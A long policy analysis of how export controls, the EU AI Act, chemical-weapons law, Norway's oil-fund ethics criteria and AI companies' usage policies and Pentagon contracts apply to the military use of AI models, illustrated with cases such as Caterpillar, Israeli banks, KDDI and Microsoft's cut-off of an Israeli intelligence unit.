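Chlorine is the clearest example of a chemical whose legal status depends on its purpose. It disinfects drinking water and is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. In January 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine used this way is a chemical weapon, but chlorine used to treat water is not. Purpose also determines whether tear gas is allowed, since police may use it against a riot but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

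A test based only on purpose would be easy to evade, because a government can claim any purpose. Limits on types and quantities give inspectors something to measure. A hospital might need a few grams of a nerve agent for research, but it has no use for several tonnes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for permitted purposes only in types and quantities that fit those purposes, and AI companies could apply a similar check. If a customer says it needs a model to search repair manuals but asks for a copy compressed to run on a small drone, the type doesn't match the stated purpose. If an office of 50 people sends millions of images an hour, the quantity is too large for ordinary office use. The comparison fails on enforcement because the convention has inspectors who can enter chemical plants, while no international body inspects military AI.

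### The EU AI Act and systems that change sides

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk. It doesn't apply to a system "where and in so far as" someone sells, deploys or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether or not anyone has modified it. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. It doesn't imply that a military system is acceptable, because lawmakers left this field to public international law and to member states, which are responsible for their own national security.

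A preamble to the Act explains what happens when a system moves:

- If a company sells a civilian system and an army uses it for defence, that use is outside the Act.
- If someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies.
- If a company sells one system for both purposes, the system is under the Act, but an army can still use it for defence outside the rules.

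Military products that pass to civilian users will probably cause the most trouble. Armies lend equipment to police and relief workers, often at short notice. A police force that borrows a military face-recognition system becomes responsible for a product it didn't choose and may not understand.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion refers to AI *systems*, while the Act has separate duties for companies that put general-purpose AI *models* on the European market, including documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment. A company that sells a model to the public still has those duties if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether they apply to a version made only for an army.

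### One adapted model under the four tests

Suppose an American company sells a model that insurers use to assess storm damage from aerial photographs. A foreign army wants to rank several thousand sites, so the company trains a version to recognise rocket launchers and command posts. The army runs this version on its ordinary servers, and officers review the ranking. A European company with the same product would face the EU rules. After an earthquake, the army lends the system to a civilian agency, which uses it to rank collapsed buildings for rescue teams.

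The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't apply to software of this kind, so its row shows the result of applying its method by analogy.

| Test | Ordinary model, unchanged | Version that finds launchers | Same version in earthquake relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "specially designed" | Released as general-purpose software | Caught if it is for use in or with a listed system, unless a release applies | No change from a single loan |
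| EU catch-all | Applies only to the listed situations, such as certain uses in an embargoed country | The same, unless the version is itself on a military list | No military end use, so the catch-all does not apply |
| Purpose, by analogy with chemicals | Allowed | Allowed for lawful targeting, but not for a forbidden weapon | Allowed |
| EU AI Act | Army's use is outside the Act | Outside the Act | Under the Act |

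The ordinary model passes almost everywhere. The adapted version is where the tests begin to disagree.

Under the American rules, what the version connects to matters as much as how it was trained. If it runs on ordinary servers and produces a list for officers to read, it may not be for use in or with any listed item, though other entries on the lists could still cover it. If the army feeds its output directly into an armed drone, the version is software for a listed weapon. It would then not qualify as general-purpose software, because its developers had a particular use in mind.

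The European catch-all may not cover the version. Using it to rank sites on an office server is not clearly the same as building it into military goods, so even use by an army under embargo might fall outside the definition, unless a sanctions law aimed at that country went further. But the EU's Common Military List includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence systems. If the version fits that entry, the adaptation has moved it from the weakest control to one of the strongest. It is no longer a dual-use item, and the company needs an arms export licence even to sell it to a friendly country.

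The purpose test restricts the version least, since identifying a rocket launcher is lawful. It is also the only one of the four tests that would require the company to refuse an *unchanged* model to a customer that wanted it for a forbidden weapon, wherever the customer was.

A model's classification can also change over time. Using it in earthquake relief immediately changes its classification under the AI Act and under a purpose test. A single loan doesn't change the American classification, which depends mainly on how the company developed the version. That classification could change later if a civilian product with equivalent software went into production, much as PAX describes for sensors. A company that classifies its model only on the day of the sale would misclassify its use in the relief mission under the AI Act.

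The export tests do not cover the most common case, in which an AI company supplies its own country's armed forces at home. Nothing is exported, so no licence is needed. The AI Act does not cover military use either. A company that treats legal clearance as its standard for military work will therefore often have no legal test to apply to its largest military customer. Any stricter limits have to come from the company's own rules or its contract.

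### What revenue thresholds measure

Investors can assess a company with mixed business more simply, by measuring how much of its income comes from the objectionable part. Norway's sovereign wealth fund can exclude mining companies and power producers that earn at least 30 per cent of their income from thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn, or base at least 30 per cent of their operations on it.

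In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to 200 million dollars each. Anthropic's securities filing shows revenue of 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, or 68 billion at an annual rate. Even if the Pentagon spent the full 200 million in one year, it would provide about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at that rate. Anthropic could accept roughly 100 such contracts at once before they made up 30 per cent of its revenue. A 5 per cent limit, like the one the investment firm Azzad uses for weapons of mass destruction, would allow 17.

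The military share of a company's revenue can also change when its military work stays the same. In the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic earned 1.4 billion dollars, and the same contract would have been about 3.6 per cent of annual revenue at that rate. Within a year, growth in the company's civilian revenue cut that share by more than nine-tenths. A small firm that earns 10 million dollars a year, 4 million of it from software that routes army ambulances, would have a military share of 40 per cent and fail the test.

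The share of a company's revenue that comes from an army shows how much the company depends on the army, which is useful to shareholders, but not how much the army depends on the company. Prices also distort this measure. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for one dollar per agency for a year, which a revenue test would count as almost nothing however many officials used it.

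Norway had the same problem with large, diversified coal companies and added absolute limits in 2019. According to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026), its oil fund can exclude a company that mines more than 20 million tonnes of coal a year or has more than 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity. In May 2020 the fund applied the new limits to companies including the mining group Glencore and the German power company RWE. The Gjedrem committee would leave the criterion unchanged.

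Numerical limits make a rule easier to apply. Tveitdal reports that the fund has excluded more than 70 companies under the coal criterion but only four under a separate climate criterion, which forbids "unacceptably high" emissions without giving a figure. Part of the gap must exist because coal companies are easy to identify, but a fund manager can also apply a limit in tonnes without arguing about what "unacceptable" means.

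Military AI has no unit of measurement comparable to the tonne for coal. A tonne of thermal coal releases roughly the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, but an AI contract might cover a year of help with travel forms or the training of a model to guide a drone, and the drone contract could well be the cheaper one. A limit on contract value could at most prompt a closer look at a large customer. A request to adapt a model is a better reason for a closer look, because a limit on contract value would miss such requests when the contract is small.

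### Whether the exemption lets every model through

The argument against a dual-use exemption for AI is that every general-purpose model has civilian uses. If those uses are enough for an exemption, the product tests will never exclude a general-purpose model, even one that steers a drone towards people. Norway could reasonably apply the exemption to aircraft and submarines because few products were really dual-use and engineers needed years to turn a civilian one into a weapon.

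Abolishing the exemption would be worse, though. A warhead plant needs electricity, and its accountants use spreadsheets. If supplying any useful product to such a plant counted as helping to make the weapon, the exclusion list would include the power company and most of the software industry, and would no longer distinguish missile makers from suppliers of ordinary goods. In the Norwegian government's 2020 report, the committee used similar reasoning when it declined to exclude all arms makers. It argued that Norway excludes every tobacco company on the assumption that all use of tobacco is harmful, and that nobody can assume the same of all weapons. That assumption is even less justified for general-purpose products such as spreadsheets.

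Both arguments are right about the products they cover, and they conflict less if the exemption applies to a particular version of a product rather than to the technology, as in Norway's treatment of submarines. A general-purpose model would stay exempt when an army buys the same version as civilians, but a version tailored to a forbidden weapon would not be. What the supplier knows should also matter, as it does under the European rules. A power company normally doesn't know what its electricity powers, but if an official told it that a new line would supply only a nerve-gas plant, the civilian uses of electricity would not excuse building the line.

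The remaining case is a model that can be put to military use without modification. Ordinary export rules and Norway's cases rested on the assumption that a civilian product needs some engineering before it can serve as a weapon. A capable model may need only a page of instructions, written by the customer after delivery, and the supplier's version would be identical to the one used in schools. Tests based on a product's design will miss such uses more often as models improve.

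The Council's reading of the Norwegian exception concerns the risk that comes from versatility itself, which a company can estimate by experiment. The company gives its ordinary model the forbidden task, with the kind of instructions and equipment a customer could supply, and compares the result with what the customer could do using older software. Several AI companies already run roughly this kind of test to see whether their models help with biological weapons. If the model adds little, it resembles the spreadsheet. If it makes the drone work, the civilian product has become an essential part of a weapon, and the company should keep the model from doing that task for anyone, including through any safeguards it builds for customers who run their own copies.

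Such a test would exempt most sales. It also covers only the product, not the customer. Norway excluded a maker of bulldozers, which have obvious civilian uses, because of what a customer did with them. An exempt chatbot can also be sold to an army that misuses it.

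## Judging the customer and its conduct

Even when nothing about a product rules out a sale, the supplier has to judge the buyer. It needs to know how the armed force fights and how far responsibility for that force's violations extends to its suppliers. Norway's Council on Ethics has worked on both problems under two of its conduct-based criteria. One covers arms sales to states that seriously and systematically break the rules on hostilities, and the other, which is broader, covers contribution to serious violations of people's rights in war. The country's oil fund has excluded a bulldozer maker and five banks over Gaza and the West Bank under the broader criterion, but no companies under the arms-sales criterion.

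### The test for arms sales

Norway adopted the arms-sales criterion in 2021, after critics objected that the fund owned companies that armed the warring parties in Yemen. Until then the Council had judged only companies. Now it also had to decide which states break the law of war, a task it described as "completely different". The method in the Council on Ethics' *Company's sale of arms to certain states* keeps the two judgments apart by taking them in order:

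1. Choose the armed conflicts to which the criterion should apply.
2. Identify the states fighting in those conflicts whose conduct falls under the criterion.
3. Identify the companies in the fund's portfolio that sell relevant types of weapon to those states.

Judging the state first should keep the Council from condemning an army because one of its suppliers is unpopular.

A state's violations count as serious and systematic if they recur over a long period because its army is unable or unwilling to follow proper procedures. The Mestad committee, which designed the criterion, meant it for forces that consistently choose targets badly, misjudge proportionality and neglect precautions, not for states that have set up the systems they need to tell civilians from military targets. The American strike on the school in Minab would therefore not be enough on its own. The Council would have to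 find the same failure in other strikes.

The weapons must be able to harm civilians directly. The committee mentioned powerful and high-tech weapons in particular. Air defence systems, weapons meant mainly for naval targets, transport aircraft and various military vehicles are not a priority.

The Council must also show with reasonable certainty that the company knew, or should have foreseen, that buyers would use its products to violate humanitarian law. A company therefore gains no advantage by not asking how they will be used. Finally, the deliveries must be current or date from the previous one to two years. There is no minimum for the size of the company, the size of the delivery, or the share of the company's revenue that comes from the sale.

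This criterion probably wouldn't cover the model an army wants for ranking its several thousand sites, because a decision-support system is hard to call a weapon. But the criterion's judgment about the state suits AI very well. A ranking model feeds into target selection and precautions, so customers that are consistently bad at both are the most likely to misuse it. An AI company could apply the Council's standard for states without limiting it to weapons.

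### Why the war in Gaza led to no arms-sales exclusions

In 2024 the Council on Ethics reviewed 14 recent arms deliveries to Israel, using data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and other sources. Its *Conflict in the West Bank and Gaza* (2025) reports that the fund had already excluded, on other grounds, the companies selling weapons that could notably affect civilians. The Council contacted one German and one American manufacturer, and neither had ongoing deliveries of a relevant type. It looked again in 2025 and again made no recommendations, explaining that the remaining deliveries had either ended or consisted of equipment the criterion was not meant to cover.

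This result isn't approval of how Israel fought. The Council assesses only companies the fund owns, and earlier exclusions, many of them over nuclear weapons, had already removed much of the American arms industry. If the Gjedrem committee's exemption for allied nuclear weapons lets those companies return to the fund, and the arms-sales criterion is kept, the Council may have to apply that criterion to some of them for the first time.

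One of the criterion's limits is hard to defend. The criterion covers a company's sales to a state at war but, in principle, not weapons that one state transfers to another. Under the American Foreign Military Sales programme, the US government buys equipment from manufacturers and passes it on to foreign armies. Read literally, the limit exempts these manufacturers' sales, even if everyone knows where the weapons are going.

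### The bulldozer maker that the fund excluded

Caterpillar's D9 is a civilian bulldozer. The company sells it to the US government, which transfers it to Israel. Other parties then add armour and weapons, and make some of the machines remote-controlled. Caterpillar has no contract with the Israeli army and does none of the military work, so a test based on the product alone would give little reason to object.

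The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Caterpillar Inc. from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) applied the broader criterion on violations in war. It relied largely on the International Court of Justice, which advised in July 2024 that Israel broke the law when it demolished Palestinian homes as punishment or because they lacked permits, which it seldom grants. According to United Nations figures, 12,936 properties have been demolished in the West Bank and East Jerusalem since 2009. In Gaza, armoured bulldozers destroyed roads and other infrastructure. The Council accepted that some military uses of Caterpillar's D9 bulldozer may be lawful, but found that the machine is central to the unlawful ones.

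A few months earlier the Council had declined to exclude makers of construction machinery in general. Owners resell these machines many times and use them for decades, so a manufacturer can rarely know who will be driving one. But Caterpillar knew who received D9s through the programme. It told the Council that they had all gone to Israel, except for a couple that may have gone to Egypt.

Caterpillar replied that it could hardly track its machines after delivery, and pointed to US government reviews that had led to restrictions on deliveries. Its point about the reviews is fair, since officials in Washington know far more about the Israeli army than a bulldozer company does. But the government lifted the restrictions in spring 2025 while the demolitions continued, and the Council concluded that Caterpillar had taken no discernible steps of its own. An AI company that relies entirely on its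 government's approval of a customer should expect the same objection.

The timing of the exclusion depended on Caterpillar's orders. The Council dropped the case in 2024 because deliveries had stopped. In May 2025 Caterpillar confirmed a new order, and on 2 July the Council recommended exclusion. The fund excluded the company in August, which angered the American government. According to Daily Maverick (2025), the fund's stake had been worth 2.1 billion dollars at the end of June. Because the guidelines concern future risk, the same past conduct led to opposite results within a year, and a company can avoid exclusion on these grounds by stopping deliveries.

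Caterpillar's complaint about losing track of its machines applies to a model whose weights the army holds, but much less to one the army uses through the supplier's servers, where the supplier can stop the service at any time.

### How close is too close

The best-known terms for degrees of involvement in harm come from the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. A company can cause a harm through its own activities, contribute to someone else's harm, or be directly linked to a harm through its products or business relationships without contributing to it. A company that causes harm must stop and help repair the damage. One that contributes must end its contribution, use its influence over the others involved, and share in the repair. One that is only linked must use its influence and consider leaving if that fails, but need not help repair the damage.

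These boundaries are hard to apply to a supplier. A cloud provider whose customer stores intercepted calls is at least linked to the surveillance. Whether it contributes to the surveillance depends on what it knew and whether it adapted the service.

Norway's fund uses its own idea of contribution rather than taking its threshold directly from the UN principles. In the *Introduction* to the Council on Ethics' 2025 annual report, the chair traces that idea through two committees. The Graver committee held that an investment could make the fund complicit only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and had a causal or systematic link to the company's operations. It excused matters over which the company had limited control. The Mestad committee loosened this, saying that "contribution" has its everyday meaning and does not require criminal complicity. A company is close to a violation if its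 actions or omissions cause or encourage a business partner to commit it, or facilitate the violation.

The Mestad committee added that the fund can exclude a company with a more distant link to a violation if the violation is particularly serious or foreseeable.

To judge how closely a company is linked to a violation, the Council looks at whether the violation depends on the company's activity, whether the company's involvement is permanent or sporadic, whether it has adapted its product, what it has done to prevent the harm, and whether its involvement is likely to continue. The Council has applied these factors to companies involved in Israeli settlements in the West Bank, which it regards as illegal.

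| Company | Connection with the settlements or the occupation | Council's view |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of settlements and roads | Customised work on the site | Exclude |
| Elbit Systems (2009) | Surveillance equipment specially developed for the separation barrier | Exclude |
| Telecoms and energy suppliers | Own operations in the settlements, which need the service | Exclude |
| Makers of building materials | Less involved, with little control over use | Keep |
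| Maker of cars used by the Israeli police | Same product sold worldwide | Keep |
| Makers of ordinary electronics and IT equipment | Same product sold worldwide | Keep |
| Tour operators and online booking services | No material contribution to keeping the settlements going | Keep |
| Food suppliers | Meet basic needs, which the law protects even for settlers | Keep |

The violation is much the same in every row, so the outcomes differ mainly because some companies are closer to it than others. The carmaker stays in the fund even though the Council considers the settlements a serious breach of international law. A grave violation therefore makes exclusion easier to justify but isn't enough on its own.

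An unmodified chatbot used by soldiers in the West Bank would resemble the police cars, while a model adapted to search intercepted calls from there would resemble Elbit's surveillance equipment.

Grova (2026) argues in *Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"*, a report for the trade union confederation LO, that the UN principles are stricter on this point. They start from the link to severe harm, whether or not the product has legitimate civilian uses, and call for heightened checks wherever there is a war. This is a sound rule for deciding when to investigate but less useful for deciding when to refuse, because almost every large technology company has some link to some war.

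### Banks with little choice

The fund excluded five Israeli banks that supplied nothing military. Under Israeli law, a contractor that builds apartment blocks must have an agreement with a financial institution, normally a bank, before it takes deposits from buyers. The bank holds the buyers' money and releases it as the building goes up, which protects them if the builder goes bankrupt. The law also applies in the settlements, so builders there cannot sell homes before finishing them without such an agreement.

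The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Bank Leumi Le-Israel BM* (2025) documents the bank's loans and guarantees for several settlement projects in 2023 and 2024. The bank answered that the settlements were a minimal share of its business. The Council gave this no significant weight and looked at how much of the settlement building the bank supported. The bank declined to give figures, so the Council relied on public information.

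The Council found no sign that banks outside Israel financed these projects, and it considered the bank closer to the violation partly because its service was hard to replace. This is consistent with the nuclear cases, in which the Council recommended excluding companies that had competitors, because being hard to replace counts against a supplier but being easy to replace doesn't excuse it. An AI company whose model is the only one that works on a classified network is in the same position as the bank until a competitor's model works there too.

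The Council also accepted that Israeli banks probably cannot refuse such customers, but recommended exclusion anyway because the violation was so serious. This is less harsh than it seems, because an investor that sells its shares is not blaming the bank for obeying the law. A supplier that the law compels to act has a better excuse than an investor, which is free to sell.

The Council first wrote to Bank Leumi in 2022 and sent a revised draft in November 2024, after the court's opinion and new evidence of lending. The Council on Ethics' *Mizrahi Tefahot Bank Ltd* gives the same reasoning for another of the five banks. Norges Bank announced the exclusions in August 2025. Daily Maverick reports that the fund's stakes in the five banks were worth a total of 661 million dollars at the end of June.

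### Telecoms companies that stayed in Myanmar

In February 2021 Myanmar's armed forces seized power and began arresting and killing opponents. The state telecoms operator, MPT, came under military control. It had a joint operation agreement with a venture owned by the Japanese companies KDDI and Sumitomo, which supplied technology and engineers. According to news reports, the authorities had ordered operators to install software for listening to calls, reading messages and tracking users in real time.

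KDDI had no direct role in the surveillance in Myanmar. It said the orders went to MPT, whose staff, as state employees, could not tell their partners about them. In its *Recommendation to exclude KDDI Corp from investment* (2023), the Council on Ethics nevertheless presumed that KDDI knew, because the reports were public. The Council asks whether a company has actively contributed to abuses, or has known about them without making an effective attempt to prevent them. If it can't prevent them, it should leave. The secrecy limited what KDDI could be told, much as military classification limits what an AI supplier can be told, but the Council did not accept it as an excuse.

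KDDI's best argument was that leaving would harm the people the Council wanted to protect, who depended on mobile phones during the war and on KDDI's engineers to keep the network running. The Council called this a potential dilemma but thought it could not be decisive while MPT was likely to keep handing over customers' data and KDDI had too little influence to stop it.

Norges Bank was less strict. It put KDDI under observation in December 2023 instead of excluding it, and did the same with Sumitomo. KDDI gives the period as three years, which would end this month. Observation seems to have had some effect, since by the end of 2025 the companies had separated the venture's organisation and finances from the state operator's and set up regular human rights checks. But the partnership continues, and the new checks don't show that the army has stopped listening in on communications. In June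 2026, Justice For Myanmar's *KDDI and Sumitomo must end irresponsible partnership with Myanmar junta telecom company* (2026) renewed the call to end the partnership, with the support of six other groups.

The Council had taken a harder line on Cognyte, a maker of surveillance tools, recommending its exclusion in June 2022 because its products could have enabled serious abuses in countries including South Sudan and Bahrain. Interception software has much less civilian benefit to weigh against its misuse than a phone network does.

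### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's review of its work for the Israeli military is the fullest public case of a technology company investigating a military customer. In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud platform or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Its staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft confirmed that it sold software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to the Israeli defence ministry. It also admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

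Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Fortune that the statement was remarkable because a company was dictating terms of use to a government at war. She compared it to a tank manufacturer telling a country what it may use the tanks for.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises the reporting. The system captured millions of calls a day, and the unit had a "customised and segregated area" within Azure. According to leaked documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were held in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

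Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit in the Israeli defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith based the decision on the principles that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and does not read its customers' content in such an investigation. The evidence came from Microsoft's business records, including those on the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

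Because of the surveillance rule, Microsoft didn't have to settle the harder questions of whether Israeli airstrikes were lawful and what its AI had contributed to them. Storing calls from a whole population broke its terms regardless of what happened next. A company that forbids only "unlawful" uses would have had to judge whether Israel was fighting the war lawfully.

The two reviews reached different answers partly because they differed in scope. The first was a general search for signs that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people, and it found none in the documents. The second checked a specific claim about a named unit, a type of data and a location. Business records can settle a claim like that without anyone opening the customer's files. Chemical weapons inspectors use a similar method when they compare the types and quantities of chemicals with their stated purpose.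 Microsoft could have made this kind of check before a newspaper prompted it to.

Staff may also have known more than headquarters did. In May 2026 Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, head of the Israeli subsidiary, had left after an investigation into its work with the defence ministry. According to The Decoder, Globes wrote that Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about that work. Legal risk probably mattered as well as principle. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes a risk of prosecution in Europe, where some of the data was held.

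The cut-off probably did little to stop the surveillance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reports the Guardian's finding that the unit seemed to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that Microsoft would not explain how it would prevent the ministry from shifting the work to other Azure subscriptions. Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* cites an Israeli official who told CNN that the decision had not harmed the army's capabilities.

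Critics could call the decision symbolic for this reason. But it did end Microsoft's own part in the system, and selling shares likewise ends only the investor's own part in a company. The refusal was also narrow. The ministry kept Microsoft's other services, including Office, Windows and protection against cyberattacks, so Microsoft did not take defensive tools away from a country under attack.

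Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* commits the company to stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews when circumstances change, clearer guidance for staff, and an anonymous reporting channel. Microsoft will also re-examine how it oversees employees who hold security clearances abroad. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that this change covers clearances from foreign governments. Employees with such clearances may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell Microsoft.

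The summary does not name the disabled services or the unit. A month earlier, the EFF, an American digital rights group, had joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. Outsiders still can't check whether the company stopped everything that broke its rules.

By Norwegian standards, Microsoft looks more closely connected to the harm than an ordinary seller of IT equipment. It knew who its customer was, provided a continuing service and, if the Guardian is right, had set up a separate area for that customer. The company does not appear in the Council on Ethics' *Serious violations of individuals' rights in situations of war or conflict*, the public list of recommendations under the criterion. Since November 2025 the Council has kept its new assessments confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has examined Microsoft since.

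### The charge of uneven treatment

Tests that judge the customer invite accusations of bias against particular customers. JLens, an investor network affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, makes this accusation against Norway's sovereign wealth fund. It calculates that the fund has excluded 32% of Israeli companies because of their conduct, compared with 2% of Chinese companies and none from Qatar or Turkey. Human rights indexes rate China, Qatar and Turkey well below Israel.

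The 32% exclusion rate is too high. JLens counts 23 exclusions out of 73 companies, but in August 2025 the fund sold 11 of the 23 without excluding them, when it dropped Israeli shares outside its benchmark index. JLens defends counting them on the grounds that the fund mentioned the humanitarian crisis in Gaza when it announced the sale. Without them, the rate is between 16% and 19%, depending on whether those companies still count as holdings. That is still far above the next highest, Egypt's 7%, which represents one company. JLens also counts companies under observation as excluded and includes cases unrelated to war, such as pollution.

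Sorting companies by headquarters is a bigger problem. The war criterion concerns what a company contributes to, wherever it is based. Caterpillar is American, and the Council's recommendations under this criterion also cover Thai, Indian, South Korean and Japanese companies, several of them over Myanmar. Israeli banks appear because they finance the settlements. An index of political freedom inside a country can't show whether its companies do anything comparable.

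JLens is more persuasive when it compares occupied territories. It finds no exclusions over Northern Cyprus and no recent or systematic ones over Tibet or Western Sahara. But the Council monitors companies that extract resources in Western Sahara, and the fund excluded the oil company Kerr-McGee over that territory in 2005, one of its first exclusions. The comparison is incomplete for Northern Cyprus and Tibet because JLens didn't check whether the fund's companies operate there.

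The Council says it deliberately avoids holding companies in Israel to a stricter standard than companies in other countries with similarly serious violations. Its record gives this some support. Of about 65 companies it examined in connection with the West Bank in 2024, it had recommended excluding two by the end of that review. Grova, who thinks the fund should do more, calls its exclusions moderate compared with those of other large Norwegian investors.

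Applying the same standards to every case doesn't guarantee equal treatment, though, because it also matters which cases are opened. The Council worked on about 100 European companies in 2025, and just under half of those cases came from lists of firms with links to the West Bank and Gaza. Its news monitoring is weaker in emerging markets, and it has had trouble getting information about Chinese companies. Even if the Council judges each case fairly, it will find against more companies from the places it examines most. Its stated method addresses the accusation that it judges Israel more harshly, but doesn't address the suspicion that it looks at Israel more often.

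Russia is a misleading comparison for another reason. Parliament and the government have decided that the fund will sell all its Russian shares as soon as it can, so the Council no longer monitors companies based there. Their low exclusion rate is therefore not evidence of leniency.

An AI company can reduce the same bias by deciding in advance what triggers a review, such as a finding by a United Nations body or an international court that a customer's army repeatedly violates the law of war. It should also record which customers it has examined, because a list of refusals doesn't show which armies it never reviewed. Most AI companies are most likely to miss their own country's army, which is usually their largest military customer and the one whose violations they have the most reason to overlook.

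## What AI companies have written into their policies and contracts

When a company supplies its own country's military, the company sets most of the limits on the work. It can write them into a public usage policy or into a military contract, which may loosen the policy and is usually secret.

### The bans that developers gave up

Most developers began with broader bans than they have now. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. An early Anthropic policy barred businesses from using Claude for "battlefield management applications". In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis.

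Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models forbids use in "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". In November 2024 Meta waived this for American government agencies and their defence contractors, and it later extended the waiver to NATO and several allied countries. The ban stayed in the text, so Meta in effect allows or forbids military use according to the customer's alliances, much like the Gjedrem committee's proposal for nuclear weapons. This rule is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download. Shortly before the waiver, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Llama.

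The Chinese developer DeepSeek prohibited "military use in any way", by any army, in the licence for its earlier models. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that sets no limits on use.

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, Google pledged not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Like the "primary effect" wording in the treaties on conventional weapons, this test applied to the product itself, and an ordinary language model would have passed it. Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google's principles still mention human oversight and international law, but they no longer mention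 weapons.

### The current clauses, sorted by test

The table sorts the main clauses by the kind of test they apply. A forbidden-use clause rules out a purpose, a tailoring clause limits how the company will adapt or deliver the model, and a customer clause depends on who is asking. The OpenAI wording from 2026 comes from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

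| Company | Text and date | Wording | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public usage policy, in force in June 2026 | No software for weapons, including "targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Forbidden use |
| Anthropic | Government exceptions, 2025 | "carefully selected government entities" | Customer |
| Anthropic | Pentagon terms, until early 2026 | No "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" | Forbidden use |
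| OpenAI | Public usage policy, October 2025 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Forbidden use |
| OpenAI | Pentagon agreement, 28 February 2026 | Not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where the rules require human control | Forbidden use |
| OpenAI | Announcement of the agreement, 28 February 2026 | No "guardrails off" models and none on "edge devices" | Tailoring |
| OpenAI | Additions of 2 March 2026 | No "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals"; agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement | Forbidden use and customer |
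| Google | Reported classified agreement, April 2026 | "any lawful government purpose" | Lawfulness, with wording against two uses |
| Meta | Llama policy, with waivers since November 2024 | "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | Forbidden use, waived by customer |
| Microsoft | Statement on Israel, September 2025 | No "mass surveillance of civilians" | Forbidden use |
| DeepSeek | Licence for R1, January 2025 | No clause | None |

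Microsoft has also drafted a code of conduct for its models. According to a September 2026 article in THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. The draft governs the model's behavior, so a model could comply fully while helping an army that bombs hospitals. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

AI companies' public policies don't fully show what armies may do with their models. Anthropic's published policy bars customers from operating software for a weapon's "targeting", so an ordinary customer who asked Claude to rank several thousand sites for attack would probably break it. The Pentagon had separate terms, under which it used Claude in Maven. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* describes how the company tailors restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards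 adequate. The page keeps the ban on designing or using weapons but leaves unclear whether ranking targets counts as using one.

### The two assurances Anthropic wanted

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for office work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had always been part of its Pentagon terms and were in force when the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) presents these facts as undisputed.

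On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, making an exception for Anthropic would have meant departing from department policy.

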